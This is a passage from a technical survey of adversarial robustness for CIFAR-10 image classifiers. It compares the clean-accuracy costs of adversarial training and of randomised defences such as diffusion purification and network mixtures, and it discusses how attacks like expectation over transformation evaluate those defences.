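The trade-off remained, though. With one million generated images, raising the TRADES weight from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12% and raised robust accuracy from 62.32% to 63.35%. Clean accuracy fell 1.3 points for each point of robust accuracy gained, a larger loss than Zhang and colleagues found along most of their curve. Weights above 5 lowered clean accuracy further without improving robustness. Robust accuracy varied by about 0.12 points across five repeated runs at weight 5, so the small differences between weights 5 and 8 may be due to chance.

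The quality of the generated images also affects both clean and robust accuracy. Researchers usually measure quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. When Wang and colleagues ran EDM for only five denoising steps, the FID was 35.54, and training on a million of these images gave 88.92% clean and 57.78% robust accuracy. With 20 steps, the FID fell to 1.82, and clean and robust accuracy rose to 91.12% and 63.35%.

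That last network can be compared with an earlier one of the same architecture, which Gowal and colleagues trained with 100 million images from an older diffusion model. The earlier network reached 87.50% clean and 63.38% robust accuracy. At practically equal robustness, the newer network's clean accuracy was 3.62 points higher, with a hundredth of the generated images and a fifth of the epochs. Part of the gain may come from labels, because the older model generated images without a specified class, whereas EDM generated each image for a given class. When Wang and colleagues ran EDM without specified classes, clean accuracy was 89.76% and robust accuracy was 62.45%.

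### Scale and the leading results

Larger networks can use more of this data. The networks below have ranked at or near the top of RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and their robust accuracy is their accuracy under AutoAttack. The first three are all WideResNet-70-16 networks with 267 million parameters.

| Network | Main change from the row above | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | No generated images | 85.29 | 57.14 |
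| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated images, longer training | 88.74 | 66.11 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million images from a better generator | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller network | 79 million parameters, more images | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, largest network | More parameters, images and computation | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse | A step added after training | 93.6 | 75.28 |

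The second and third networks used the same batch size and number of training epochs, so the better generator probably accounts for most of the 4.5-point gain in each column. Peng and colleagues then raised the robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.07% by changing the WideResNet design.

Bartoldson and colleagues replaced trial and error with a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and of the training set. They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. For images as good as real ones, their formula is

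$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results ($\beta$ is not the TRADES weight here). $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images, and it is higher when the generated images are poorer. The loss mixes clean and attacked images, as in TRADES.

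According to the fitted law, parameters and training images should grow at roughly the same rate when the images are good, and Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network less than a third of the size on more images, with about the same amount of computation. Its robust accuracy was 0.90 points higher than that of Wang and colleagues' network, and its clean accuracy was 0.14 points lower. Another of their networks, trained without any real CIFAR-10 images, reached 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% robust accuracy.

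The same law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computation. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified to three members of their team and to GPT-4. They judged 727 invalid, because an attack within the budget had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into a clear picture of something else. If the human viewers had classified all the remaining attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

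This weakens the argument from distance. At 8/255, some pictures can apparently be changed so that people see a different class, and a network that was robust on them would have to answer "horse" when people see a deer. Bartoldson and colleagues also report preliminary signs that attacks during training produce such images. Training on them with the original labels could plausibly lower clean accuracy somewhat, but they did not measure this. Their study was also small, and the viewers knew its purpose. Excluding the invalid images would raise the best network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, still far from the human figure.

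The highest entry comes from a modification made after training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, suspected that small variations around a feature's mean carry little information about the image but that an attacker can exploit them. They took an adversarially trained network and measured the mean and standard deviation of each internal channel on the training images. Their operator replaces any value within a chosen number of standard deviations of its channel's mean with that mean, and leaves other values unchanged. They searched for the band width that gave the most robustness without hurting clean accuracy. On the network with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, the operator raised robust accuracy by 1.57 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 0.1 points.

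The 75.28% warrants more caution than the other figures because the operator can hinder gradient-based attacks. Its output is constant inside the band, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues note that this would block training, so they add the operator afterwards. AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradients, but a more demanding test would compute gradients without the operator and then apply the resulting perturbations to the full network.

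Bunzel found no RobustBench model newer than 2024, so later methods, such as *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training*, have to be judged from their own papers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) goes beyond generated images by training the classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model. It reports consistent improvements to adversarial training across settings and datasets.

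In the notation of the matched gap, the largest network of Bartoldson and colleagues shows that $A_D(r)$ for adversarial training is at least 93.68% for any robust accuracy $r$ up to 73.71%, if we take the AutoAttack figures at face value. The true curve is probably higher at lower values of $r$, because the leading networks were tuned for the most robustness. Wang and colleagues' experiment with the TRADES weight suggests that a large network tuned for less robustness would keep perhaps another percentage point of clean accuracy.

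### The cost depends on the reference

The accuracy cost of that 93.68% network is 1.10 points if we subtract from 94.78%, the clean accuracy of RobustBench's undefended reference. It is 5.82 points if we subtract from 99.50%, the best standard classifier that Bunzel found. *VanillaBench* collects such differences for all 186 defended models on four RobustBench leaderboards and several choices of reference. Bunzel took the defended models' accuracies from the leaderboards and the standard models' accuracies from published sources, and trained no new networks. For the 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in L-infinity, the mean costs are:

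| Reference | Defended models | Mean cost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard model, 99.50% | 98 | 12.01 |
| Best standard model up to the year of publication | 98 | 11.92 |
| Median standard model, 98.90% | 98 | 11.41 |
| Same or similar architecture | 96 | 7.59 |
| Exactly the same architecture | 41 | 7.92 |
| Best standard model, for the ten most robust models only | 10 | 5.85 |

The 12-point average loss in clean accuracy covers networks from 2018 to 2024 with very different robust accuracies, so it does not measure the loss at any particular level of robustness. The ten most robust networks lost less than half as much clean accuracy as the average network, although larger weights in TRADES led to larger losses. Both findings hold because changing the weight moves one network along its own trade-off curve, while the newest networks, with more parameters and training data, lie on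 better curves.

Matching the architecture removes one difference between a defended network and its reference, but many of the matches are loose. Of the 184 matches across the four leaderboards, 94 use a related architecture, or proxy, because Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact one. On the CIFAR-10 L-infinity leaderboard, 55 of the 96 matches are proxies. The mean loss of clean accuracy there is 7.34 points for proxies and 7.92 for exact matches, so the proxies change the overall average only slightly.

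They matter more for the leading networks. Bunzel uses WideResNet-40-8, whose accuracy is 95.34%, as the undefended proxy for WideResNet-70-16. We estimate that the proxy has roughly 36 million parameters, scaling up from a narrower version that Bartoldson and colleagues list, while WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million. The reference accuracy for WideResNet-28-10, also much smaller than WideResNet-70-16, is higher, at 96.0%. Wang and colleagues' best network is therefore 2.09 points less accurate than its proxy and 2.75 points less accurate than a standard WideResNet-28-10. With the same proxy, one defended network on the L2 leaderboard appears 0.17 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart.

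The standard and adversarially trained networks also differ in their training data. Bunzel takes the standard accuracies from the 2016 paper that introduced WideResNets, before anyone trained on millions of diffusion-generated images, while Wang and colleagues trained their network with 50 million of them. If these images would also have raised a standard network's accuracy, 2.09 points understates the loss due to adversarial training. Measuring the loss directly would require training the same architecture twice on the same images, once with the attack and once without. The drops of 6.65 and 10.37 points reported by Zhang and colleagues come closer to that design, but they are for a network trained in 2019 without extra data.

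Measuring from the 99.50% reference may instead overstate the clean accuracy lost to robustness, because the gap may also reflect better architectures and more data. Bunzel's list of standard models includes some pre-trained on huge outside image collections, an advantage that most of the defended networks lacked. Leaving out the models marked as using extra data does not change the best figure, but Bunzel warns that these marks may be unreliable.

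Some of the paper's figure captions also contradict its tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any defended CIFAR-10 model, but the tables give an average of 87.49%. Another gives 64% as the highest robust accuracy, which is more than eleven points below MeanSparse's. The tables are consistent with the published results of the individual models, and the numbers above come from the tables and the main text.

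### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

In Bunzel's table for these 98 models, the smallest drop in clean accuracy from the best standard classifier is 4.27 points, leaving 95.23%. Bunzel attributes this result to MixedNUTS, a blend of a standard and a robust network, but that system's leaderboard entry lists 95.19%, so either the attribution is wrong or the figures come from different versions.

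Bai and colleagues explain why blending a standard network with a robust one can help. The standard network is more accurate on clean images but less accurate under attack. If the blend followed whichever network was more confident, an attacker could fool it by making the standard network confidently wrong, so the blend gives the robust network more weight. The standard network can still correct the robust network's mistakes on clean images, because a robust network tends to be much less confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

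The condition for surviving an attack follows from a short calculation. Let $w$ be the weight on the robust network, and let $m$ be the smallest lead, in probability, that the robust network gives the correct class over any other class within the budget. At worst, the standard network gives probability 1 to a wrong class and 0 to the correct one. The correct class then leads in the blend by at least

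$$w\,m - (1-w),$$

which is positive whenever $m > (1-w)/w$. With a weight of 0.8 the robust network needs a lead of more than 0.25, and with a weight of 0.6 it needs more than 0.67. The user can adjust $w$ after training, so a single pair of networks yields a whole trade-off curve. If a proof guarantees the lead $m$, the blend inherits a guarantee as well.

Bai and colleagues go further by using a third network to set the weight for each image. This network is trained to detect attacks, and it gives the robust network more weight when it detects signs of one. Such detectors have a weak record. Bai and colleagues cite work in which attackers fooled the detector and the classifier at once, and they found their mixing network robust against the types of attack used in its training. They therefore trained it on a version of AutoAttack that targets the whole system. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset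 with 100 classes, the blend reached 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues' best network on that dataset reached 75.22% and 42.67%, so the blend was about ten points more accurate on clean images and about four points less accurate under attack.

On CIFAR-10, the matched gap at MixedNUTS's robust accuracy of 69.71% is 1.51 points in favour of the blend. Among the adversarially trained networks in the table that are at least as robust, the highest clean accuracy is 93.68%. However, the two results may not use the same training data. Standard networks often gain a lot from pre-training on larger datasets, while Bai and colleagues consider the benefit for robust networks less well understood and possibly smaller. They count the ability to use a pre-trained standard network as one of the main advantages of blending. When a blend uses one, some of its lead in clean accuracy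 comes from images that the adversarially trained network was not trained on, and a comparison within a fixed resource budget would have to count those images.

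## What randomised defences make random, and what that costs in clean accuracy

Randomised defences instead lose clean accuracy because the random disturbance they add at each prediction must be large enough to mask the attacker's change, and a disturbance that large can also hide details needed to recognise an ordinary image. Because the disturbance is random, clean and robust accuracy are both averages over the random draws.

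### Noise on the image or inside the network

The simplest defence adds a random number to each of the 3,072 values of an image before it enters the network. Their standard deviation sets the strength of the noise. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of Gaussian noise and of Laplace noise, in which very large values are more common. Their undefended network had 95.8% clean accuracy. They scaled pixel values to run from -1 to 1, so the table also gives the noise in steps of 1/255, the unit of the attacker's budget.

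| Standard deviation | In steps of 1/255 | Clean, Gaussian (%) | Clean, Laplace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| 0.13 | 16.6 | 93.1 | 92.9 |
| 0.20 | 25.5 | 91.3 | 91.9 |
| 0.32 | 40.8 | 87.6 | 89.1 |
| 0.50 | 63.8 | 82.4 | 84.6 |

Noise of 6.4 steps, not far below the attacker's limit of 8, lowers clean accuracy by less than a point. Gaussian noise of 41 steps lowers it by 8.2 points, to about the same level as Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network (87.3%).

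These networks were given noisy images during training too. Pinot and colleagues warn that adding noise only at prediction time ruins accuracy, because the network then has to classify a kind of image it was never trained on.

Weak noise guarantees little because it leaves an image and its attacked version easy to tell apart. An L2 budget of 0.5 becomes 1.0 on the scale from -1 to 1. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image and its attacked version therefore gives two distributions of noisy images whose centres are up to 1.0 apart. At that distance, the best possible test for telling which distribution a noisy image came from is right with probability $\Phi(1/(2\sigma))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\sigma = 0.5$ this is 84%, so the attack can lower the network's chance of a correct answer by at most 68 percentage points. At $\sigma =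 0.01$ the distributions hardly overlap, so the noise guarantees nothing. Pinot and colleagues prove similar results for a wider class of noise. They also point out that as noise grows without limit, the network's answers approach a uniform guess among the ten classes, so clean and robust accuracy both approach 10%.

The defender can also add the noise inside the network, because the layers after it cannot make the noisy versions of two inputs easier to tell apart. With Gaussian noise on the output of the first layer, clean accuracy was 91.6% at a standard deviation of 1.0 and 88.6% at 2.0. These standard deviations can't be compared directly with those for noise added to the image, because the values inside a network are not on the same scale as pixels. The accuracies therefore don't establish Pinot and colleagues' interpretation that the network tolerates more noise there. It would be more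 useful to compare clean accuracies at equal robustness.

Each prediction in these experiments uses a single draw, unlike the majority vote in randomised smoothing.

### Random image transformations

*'What's in the box?!'* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2021) describes another group of defences, which change the image's geometry by randomly cropping, rescaling or padding it before classification. The size or position is random, and the range of possible values sets the strength. CIFAR-10 images leave little room for this, since cropping one from 32 by 32 pixels to 28 by 28 already discards 23% of it.

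Attackers later defeated most of these defences by averaging gradients over many random transformations. Some defences also included steps without a usable gradient, such as JPEG compression, which the attackers replaced with smooth approximations. Once an attack has removed nearly all of a defence's robustness, the defence's clean accuracy can contribute to $A_D(r)$ only for $r$ near zero, so it hardly matters for a comparison at equal robustness.

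### Diffusion purification

Purification tries to repair the image after adding noise to it. The defender first mixes the image $x$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-\beta_i),$$

where the small numbers $\beta_i$ fix how much noise each of the $t$ steps adds. A diffusion model then works back through the same number of steps. At each one it estimates the noise in the picture, removes part of it and usually adds a little fresh noise. An ordinary classifier labels the result. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier has to train on attacked images.

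DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, uses 100 steps on CIFAR-10. With the usual schedule, in which $\beta_i$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, 100 steps scale the image to about 95% of its original values and add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. That is five times the largest change an attacker can make to any value at 8/255, and as much noise as in the fifth row of the table above. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 89.71% clean accuracy for DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, compared with 87.6% for the network that classified the noisy images directly. The purification result comes from only 512 test images, so the two-point advantage is uncertain.

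The number of noise steps controls the trade-off. If there are too few, the attacker's change survives, but if there are too many, the noise covers real details and the diffusion model fills the gaps with plausible ones that may belong to another class. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the classifier labels a dog as a frog after 100 steps but classifies it correctly after 60. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists results for three noise levels on ImageNet, a dataset of larger pictures in 1,000 classes. Increasing the level from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered DiffPure's clean accuracy from 73.96% to 72.85% and raised its robust accuracy by almost eight points. At 0.4, clean accuracy fell to 61.71%, and robust accuracy fell nearly to its value at 0.2.

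Randomness in the denoising also matters. Sun and colleagues ran DiffPure with DDIM, a faster sampler that normally adds no fresh noise during denoising. Clean accuracy rose to 91.54%, but robust accuracy fell by about ten points.

### Spending the noise where it is needed

DiffPure treats every image as if an attacker had altered it, so unmodified images get more noise than they need. Sun and colleagues adjust the number of steps for each image instead. They use a network that estimates the *score*, the direction in which an image would have to change to become more typical of the training data. The length of this vector, the score norm, tends to grow with the size of the attacker's change. If $s(x)$ is the score norm averaged over several noise levels, the number of steps is

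$$t(x) = \frac{t^* + b}{1+\exp\big(-(s(x)-\mu)/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $t^*$ is DiffPure's fixed setting, $\mu$ is the mean score norm of 5,000 clean images, $\tau$ controls how sharply the noise rises, and $b$ lets suspicious images get more than $t^*$ steps. An image with an average score norm gets half the maximum number of steps.

Sun and colleagues added this rule to DiffPure and two related methods, GDMP and GNS. GDMP steers the denoising to keep the result close to the input, and GNS purifies the image in several rounds with a gradual noise schedule. The table shows clean accuracy without and with the rule.

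| Method | WideResNet-28-10 (%) | WideResNet-70-16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.71 → 93.29 | 90.89 → 94.47 |
| GDMP | 92.45 → 94.08 | 93.10 → 95.57 |
| GNS | 90.10 → 93.55 | 89.39 → 93.82 |

The new rule raises DiffPure's clean accuracy by 3.58 points with either classifier, or about 18 of the 512 images, and changes its robust accuracy at 8/255 by less than a point in the main white-box test. With the smaller classifier, DiffPure's clean accuracy was 5.07 points below RobustBench's undefended reference of 94.78%, and is 1.49 points below it with the new rule. Much of DiffPure's loss therefore came from using one noise level for all images. The rule adds about half a second to the four seconds DiffPure needs per image on an A100 GPU.

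Pei and colleagues vary the noise within each image. They find the regions where the classifier's internal activations are strongest, assuming the attacker's changes do the most damage there. Those regions get noise at level 0.2 and the rest gets 0.05, compared with DiffPure's 0.1 everywhere. The diffusion model first restores the heavily noised regions, using the rest of the image as a guide, and then denoises the whole image. Raising the activation threshold for heavy noise leaves more of the image nearly intact and improves clean accuracy, but setting it too high leaves parts of the attack in place. At the chosen setting, clean accuracy was 93.16% with WideResNet-28-10, against 90.07% for DiffPure.

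Some of that three-point lead may come from the diffusion model. Pei and colleagues used EDM, the generator that greatly improved Wang and colleagues' adversarial training, and the DiffPure figure may come from an older model. Results for the same purifier also vary between papers. GDMP has 92.45% clean accuracy in Sun and colleagues' tests but 89.96% in Pei and colleagues' table, again with WideResNet-28-10. That 2.49-point difference is larger than GDMP's gain from sample-specific noise.

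### Random starting states

Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), the method of *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, leaves the image alone and draws the network's starting state at random. Each position in its internal feature map holds 64 oscillators, which are like clock hands: vectors of length 1 that can only turn. They start out pointing in random directions. In each of three updates, an oscillator $x_k$ changes according to

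$$x_k \leftarrow \Pi\Big(x_k + \gamma\big[\Omega_k x_k + \mathrm{Proj}_{x_k}\big(y_k + \textstyle\sum_j J_{kj}x_j\big)\big]\Big).$$

The term $\Omega_k x_k$ makes the hand rotate at its own learned speed, $y_k$ pulls it in a direction that depends on the image, and the learned weights $J_{kj}$ let nearby hands pull on it. $\mathrm{Proj}$ keeps only the part of the pull that turns the hand, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ resets the length to 1. The next layer uses only the hands' directions relative to one another, so turning them all by the same angle does not change its output. Intuitively, when a small change to the image disturbs a few hands, their neighbours pull them back.

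Training uses no adversarial images. The network first learns, without labels, to predict its representation of one altered view of a picture from another view, and then learns the ten classes in the usual way. Its clean accuracy is 86.81%, compared with 84.99% without the first stage.

The drop in clean accuracy again depends on the reference. It is 7.97 points relative to RobustBench's undefended network. The same tests include an ordinary ResNet-50, but its clean accuracy is only 82.17%, which is weak for CIFAR-10 and lower than OPL's. A closer match is OPL with four-dimensional oscillators instead of two-dimensional ones, which has 92.06% clean accuracy and almost no robustness. Relative to that version, the drop is 5.25 points.

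The random start can only be switched on or off. One run with it switched off reached 85.25% clean accuracy and slightly higher robust accuracy than the main result. Little of OPL's robustness may come from the random draw, but other settings differed too, so this run doesn't isolate the effect of randomness. The exact clean accuracy is also slightly uncertain. One table in the paper lists 86.81% for 400 epochs of pretraining, while another lists it for 700 epochs and gives 87.20% for a 400-epoch run. Of two further runs with identical listed settings, one has 87.91% clean and 75.85% robust accuracy, and the other has 89.61% clean and 30.13% robust accuracy.

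### Random choice between networks

Choosing randomly between networks can fill gaps in a trade-off curve, but it can also be a defence in its own right. The probability of choosing each network sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. The mixture's clean accuracy is a weighted average of its members' accuracies, so it is lower than that of the most accurate member. The reason to accept this loss would be higher accuracy under attack.

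Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) use game theory to argue for such a gain in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. Their game has two classes, positive and negative. The defender chooses a classifier, the attacker chooses how to change each example within the budget, and the attacker's payoff is the error rate. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own choice.

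If attacks carry no penalty, there can be a trivial equilibrium in which the attacker pushes every example towards the boundary between the classes and the defender has no reason to move the boundary. The argument therefore includes a penalty $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for each example the attacker moves. (In a second version, the penalty depends on the distance moved.) The attacker then moves only examples where the attack will succeed.

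A strip as wide as the perturbation budget lies on the positive side of the boundary. The attacker moves every positive example in this strip across the boundary and leaves the few negative examples where they are, because the classifier already gets them wrong. The strip then contains only negative examples, so the defender should relabel it as negative. This shifts the boundary and changes the attacker's best attack. The same thing happens whichever classifier the defender starts with, so the game has no equilibrium when both players choose deterministically.

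For every deterministic classifier, there is an attack against which some other classifier does better. Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training will never achieve a perfect defence. But the theorem does not rule out a deterministic classifier having the lowest worst-case error. In practice the defender commits first and the attacker responds, so the defender needs low worst-case error rather than an equilibrium.

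Their second theorem does concern the worst case. It applies to a mixture that uses any classifier $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$, the best reply to the optimal attack on $h_1$, with probability $1-\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is below 1 but greater than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, the attacker's best payoff is strictly lower against this mixture than against $h_1$ alone. An attack on an example near $h_1$'s boundary now succeeds with probability $\alpha$ instead of always. The second classifier exposes some new examples, but attacks on these succeed only with probability $1-\alpha$, which is less than the attack penalty $\lambda$, so the attacker does not attack them.

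The paper illustrates the idea with a drawing of two groups of points. The attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which prevents five of these attacks but allows four new ones, leaving seven. An even mixture leaves two of the original attacks intact, halves the success rate of the other six and adds three that succeed half the time. On average, $2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5$ attacks succeed.

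Pinot and colleagues then built a mixture of two networks for CIFAR-10. The first is adversarially trained. The second is trained in the ordinary way on images that fool the first, and is used 20% of the time. Clean accuracy was 80% for the mixture, 83% for adversarial training alone and 88% for an undefended network. If the mixture's first network also had 83%, the second must have had about 68%, since $0.8 \times 83 + 0.2 \times 68 = 80$. Pinot and colleagues report that the mixture was more accurate under PGD, at 55% compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

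### Replies to the game argument

The theorem depends on $\lambda$, the penalty for attacking. At $\lambda = 0.01$, its condition limits the second classifier to answering less than 1% of the time. Researchers usually measure robust accuracy with no penalty for changes within the budget, which means $\lambda = 0$, and then no mixture satisfies the condition. A mixture can still help in that case, but only if it protects more examples than it newly exposes, as in the drawing.

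The experimental gain has not held up either, because Dbouk and Shanbhag broke this defence with their attack designed for random choices between models. The defence's published results already gave grounds for doubt. One test used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a small change that fools the network, with an L2 limit of 0.8. A network with adversarial training alone had 35% accuracy in that test. If the mixture's first network is no more robust than that one, an attacker can ignore the second network and use the same attack to fool the first on at least 65% of images. The mixture is right at most 20% of the time on those images, so its overall accuracy cannot exceed $35 + 0.2 \times 65 = 48\%$. The paper that proposed the defence reports 53%, so its attack on the mixture was weaker than this simple one.

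A theoretical reply is that, with two classes and no penalty on the attacker for perturbing images, a deterministic classifier can always do as well as a randomised one. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier answers "positive" for image $x$. For each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, let $h_t$ be the deterministic classifier that answers "positive" whenever $p(x) > t$. If the attacker can push $p$ for a positive image down to $m$ but no lower, the randomised classifier is wrong with probability $1-m$, and $h_t$ is wrong whenever $t \ge m$, which is also a fraction $1-m$ of all thresholds. The same holds for negative images. The robust accuracy of the randomised classifier is therefore the average of the robust accuracies of all the $h_t$, so at least one $h_t$ must match or beat it.

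Clean accuracy averages out in the same way, so for any fixed weighting of clean and robust accuracy, some threshold gives a total at least as high as the randomised classifier's. For a mixture of two networks with unequal weights, there are only three classifiers to try: the more probable network, "positive if either network answers positive" and "positive only if both do". The deterministic version needs more computation, because it has to run both networks or, for noise injection, estimate $p(x)$ from many draws. The proof also fails if the attacker incurs a penalty for each attack, since an attacker who knows the threshold then makes only attacks that are certain to work. This is why the proof does not contradict the theorem about mixtures.

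With more than two classes, randomness can help even when the attacker is not penalised for changing an image. In a hypothetical example, five images of different classes form a ring, and the attacker can turn any two neighbours into the same picture but no other pair. A deterministic classifier gives each shared picture only one label, so it can't classify both neighbours correctly under attack. At most two of the five images can withstand attack, which gives a robust accuracy of 40%. A randomised classifier that gives each shared picture either neighbour's class with equal probability is right half the time on every image, which raises robust accuracy to 50%. It could do this by choosing at random between two networks, one that outputs the clockwise neighbour's class and one that outputs the anticlockwise neighbour's, although each network alone would have 0% robust accuracy.

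CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but it may contain no such rings. The argument from distance that Bai and colleagues cite would rule them out. If that argument holds, a perfect deterministic classifier exists, and randomness could not improve on it. Mixing could still help in practice because the networks people can train make mistakes, but this depends on finding networks that are fooled by different changes. Dbouk and Shanbhag doubt that such networks are easy to find.

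Abdelnabi and Fritz train three to eight networks together on CIFAR-10 and add a penalty whenever a change to an image that raises one network's loss also raises another's. They report that clean accuracy does not suffer, in contrast to adversarial training. However, they draw a network once for each deployed copy, not for each prediction, so each copy is deterministic and has no defence against a white-box attacker. They hope that images made by attacking one copy will not fool the copies that other people use.

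### Defences that belong to both families

Some randomised defences also use adversarial training. Pinot and colleagues' mixture uses it for its main network. Lin and colleagues' adversarial training on purification, which Pei and colleagues include in their comparison, applies random transformations to the image and reconstructs it with an adversarially trained purifier network. Its clean accuracy is 90.62% with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and 91.99% with WideResNet-70-16. DiffPure and its variants, OPL, and the noise-trained networks use no attacked images in training.

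A hybrid can be counted as either adversarial training or a randomised defence, and the choice can change the gap in clean accuracy between the two families at equal robustness. Counting the mixture only as a randomised defence wrongly attributes to randomness the robustness that its first network learned from attacked images. Comparing a hybrid with its own adversarially trained part avoids this problem. In that comparison, adding randomness lowers the mixture's clean accuracy by three points, while its total loss relative to the undefended network is eight points.

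## Testing a randomised defence before its robustness is matched

A tester can measure a randomised defence's clean accuracy just by running it on ordinary images. Robust accuracy is much harder to measure, and errors in the estimate can be large enough to determine the result of a comparison at equal robustness. Estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy, for example, have fallen by about 25 percentage points since it first appeared.

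### Averaging over random draws

PGD moves an image in the direction that raises the loss. In a randomised defence, the loss depends on both the image and the random draws $\xi$, such as the noise values in purification or the starting directions of OPL's oscillators. Each set of draws gives a different gradient, so a step along one gradient may raise the loss only for that set, which the defence will almost never use again.

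Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the single gradient with an average over $K$ sets of draws:

$$\hat g_K(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L\big(f_{\xi_k}(x),\,y\big).$$

This average estimates the gradient of the expected loss, which does not depend on any particular draw. Because the draws are independent, the variance of each of its 3,072 entries falls in proportion to $1/K$, and the typical error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many draws.

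L-infinity PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the correct sign 58% of the time, the average of 20 draws has it 81% of the time, and the average of 100 draws has it 98% of the time.

The averaging takes a lot of compute. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step computes 4,000 gradients for each image. For DiffPure, each gradient has to pass back through 100 denoising steps, so the attack needs 400,000 backward passes through the diffusion model per image.

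*Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021) added random noise to a network's output at prediction time, but a white-box attacker overcame it by averaging over a few draws. EOT works less well when the gradients for different draws have little in common, because they largely cancel. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, aim for this by training four small image filters for ImageNet classifiers and penalising any alignment between the filters' gradients. They deny that this merely hides the gradient, since every filter remains differentiable. But an attacker can compute the exact average over four filters, so the protection depends on whether a single change to the image can fool most of them at once.

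AutoAttack-rand, the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, usually averages over 20 draws. It keeps two of the gradient attacks, APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with the loss that compares class scores. It leaves out FAB and Square Attack, so it has no gradient-free attack.

### Three meanings of robust accuracy

Even a perfect attack would not settle the robust accuracy of a randomised defence, because papers use the term for three different quantities. Take one test image, and let $c(\delta,\xi)$ be 1 if the defence classifies it correctly after the change $\delta$ with draws $\xi$, and 0 otherwise. Two of the quantities are

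$$A_{\text{fresh}} = \min_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[c(\delta,\xi)\big], \qquad A_{\text{known}} = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\min_{\delta} c(\delta,\xi)\big],$$

each averaged over the test set.

For $A_{\text{fresh}}$, the attacker commits to a change before the defence makes its random draws, and the score is the chance of a correct answer. This fits an attacker who gets one attempt and cannot see the random numbers, as with an automated check that accepts a single upload. If the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer, the score no longer fits, because a defence that classifies an altered image correctly 80% of the time will be correct on all of ten independent attempts only about 11% of the time.

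In a majority vote, the defender runs the defence many times on the same image and takes the most common answer. The attacker still doesn't know the draws, but repeated submissions help much less because the vote rarely changes. Voting can raise or lower an image's score. If the correct class wins 60% of single draws, a vote over 101 draws is right about 98% of the time. If one wrong class wins 60%, the vote is almost always wrong, even if the correct class wins the other 40%. Random self-ensemble, a defence in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, instead averages the predictions over many draws of noise. With either method, each extra run adds computation.

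For $A_{\text{known}}$, the attacker knows the draws in advance and can tailor the change to them. A real attacker knows the draws after stealing the seed of the random number generator, or when the system reuses the same draws to give repeatable answers.

An attacker who knows the draws can do everything that one who doesn't know them can, so the true value of $A_{\text{known}}$ is never above that of $A_{\text{fresh}}$. (The same reasoning gave the guarantee for choosing randomly between two networks.) The gap can be wide even if both attacks are perfect. Suppose a defence has only two equally likely sets of draws, and each set can be fooled by some change to the image, but no single change fools both. Then $A_{\text{fresh}}$ is 50% and $A_{\text{known}}$ is 0%.

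### How DiffPure's figure fell

The paper that proposed DiffPure reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) and *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) later tested it with better gradients. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) cites the result of a third group, which controlled the randomness.

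| Test of DiffPure | What changed | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
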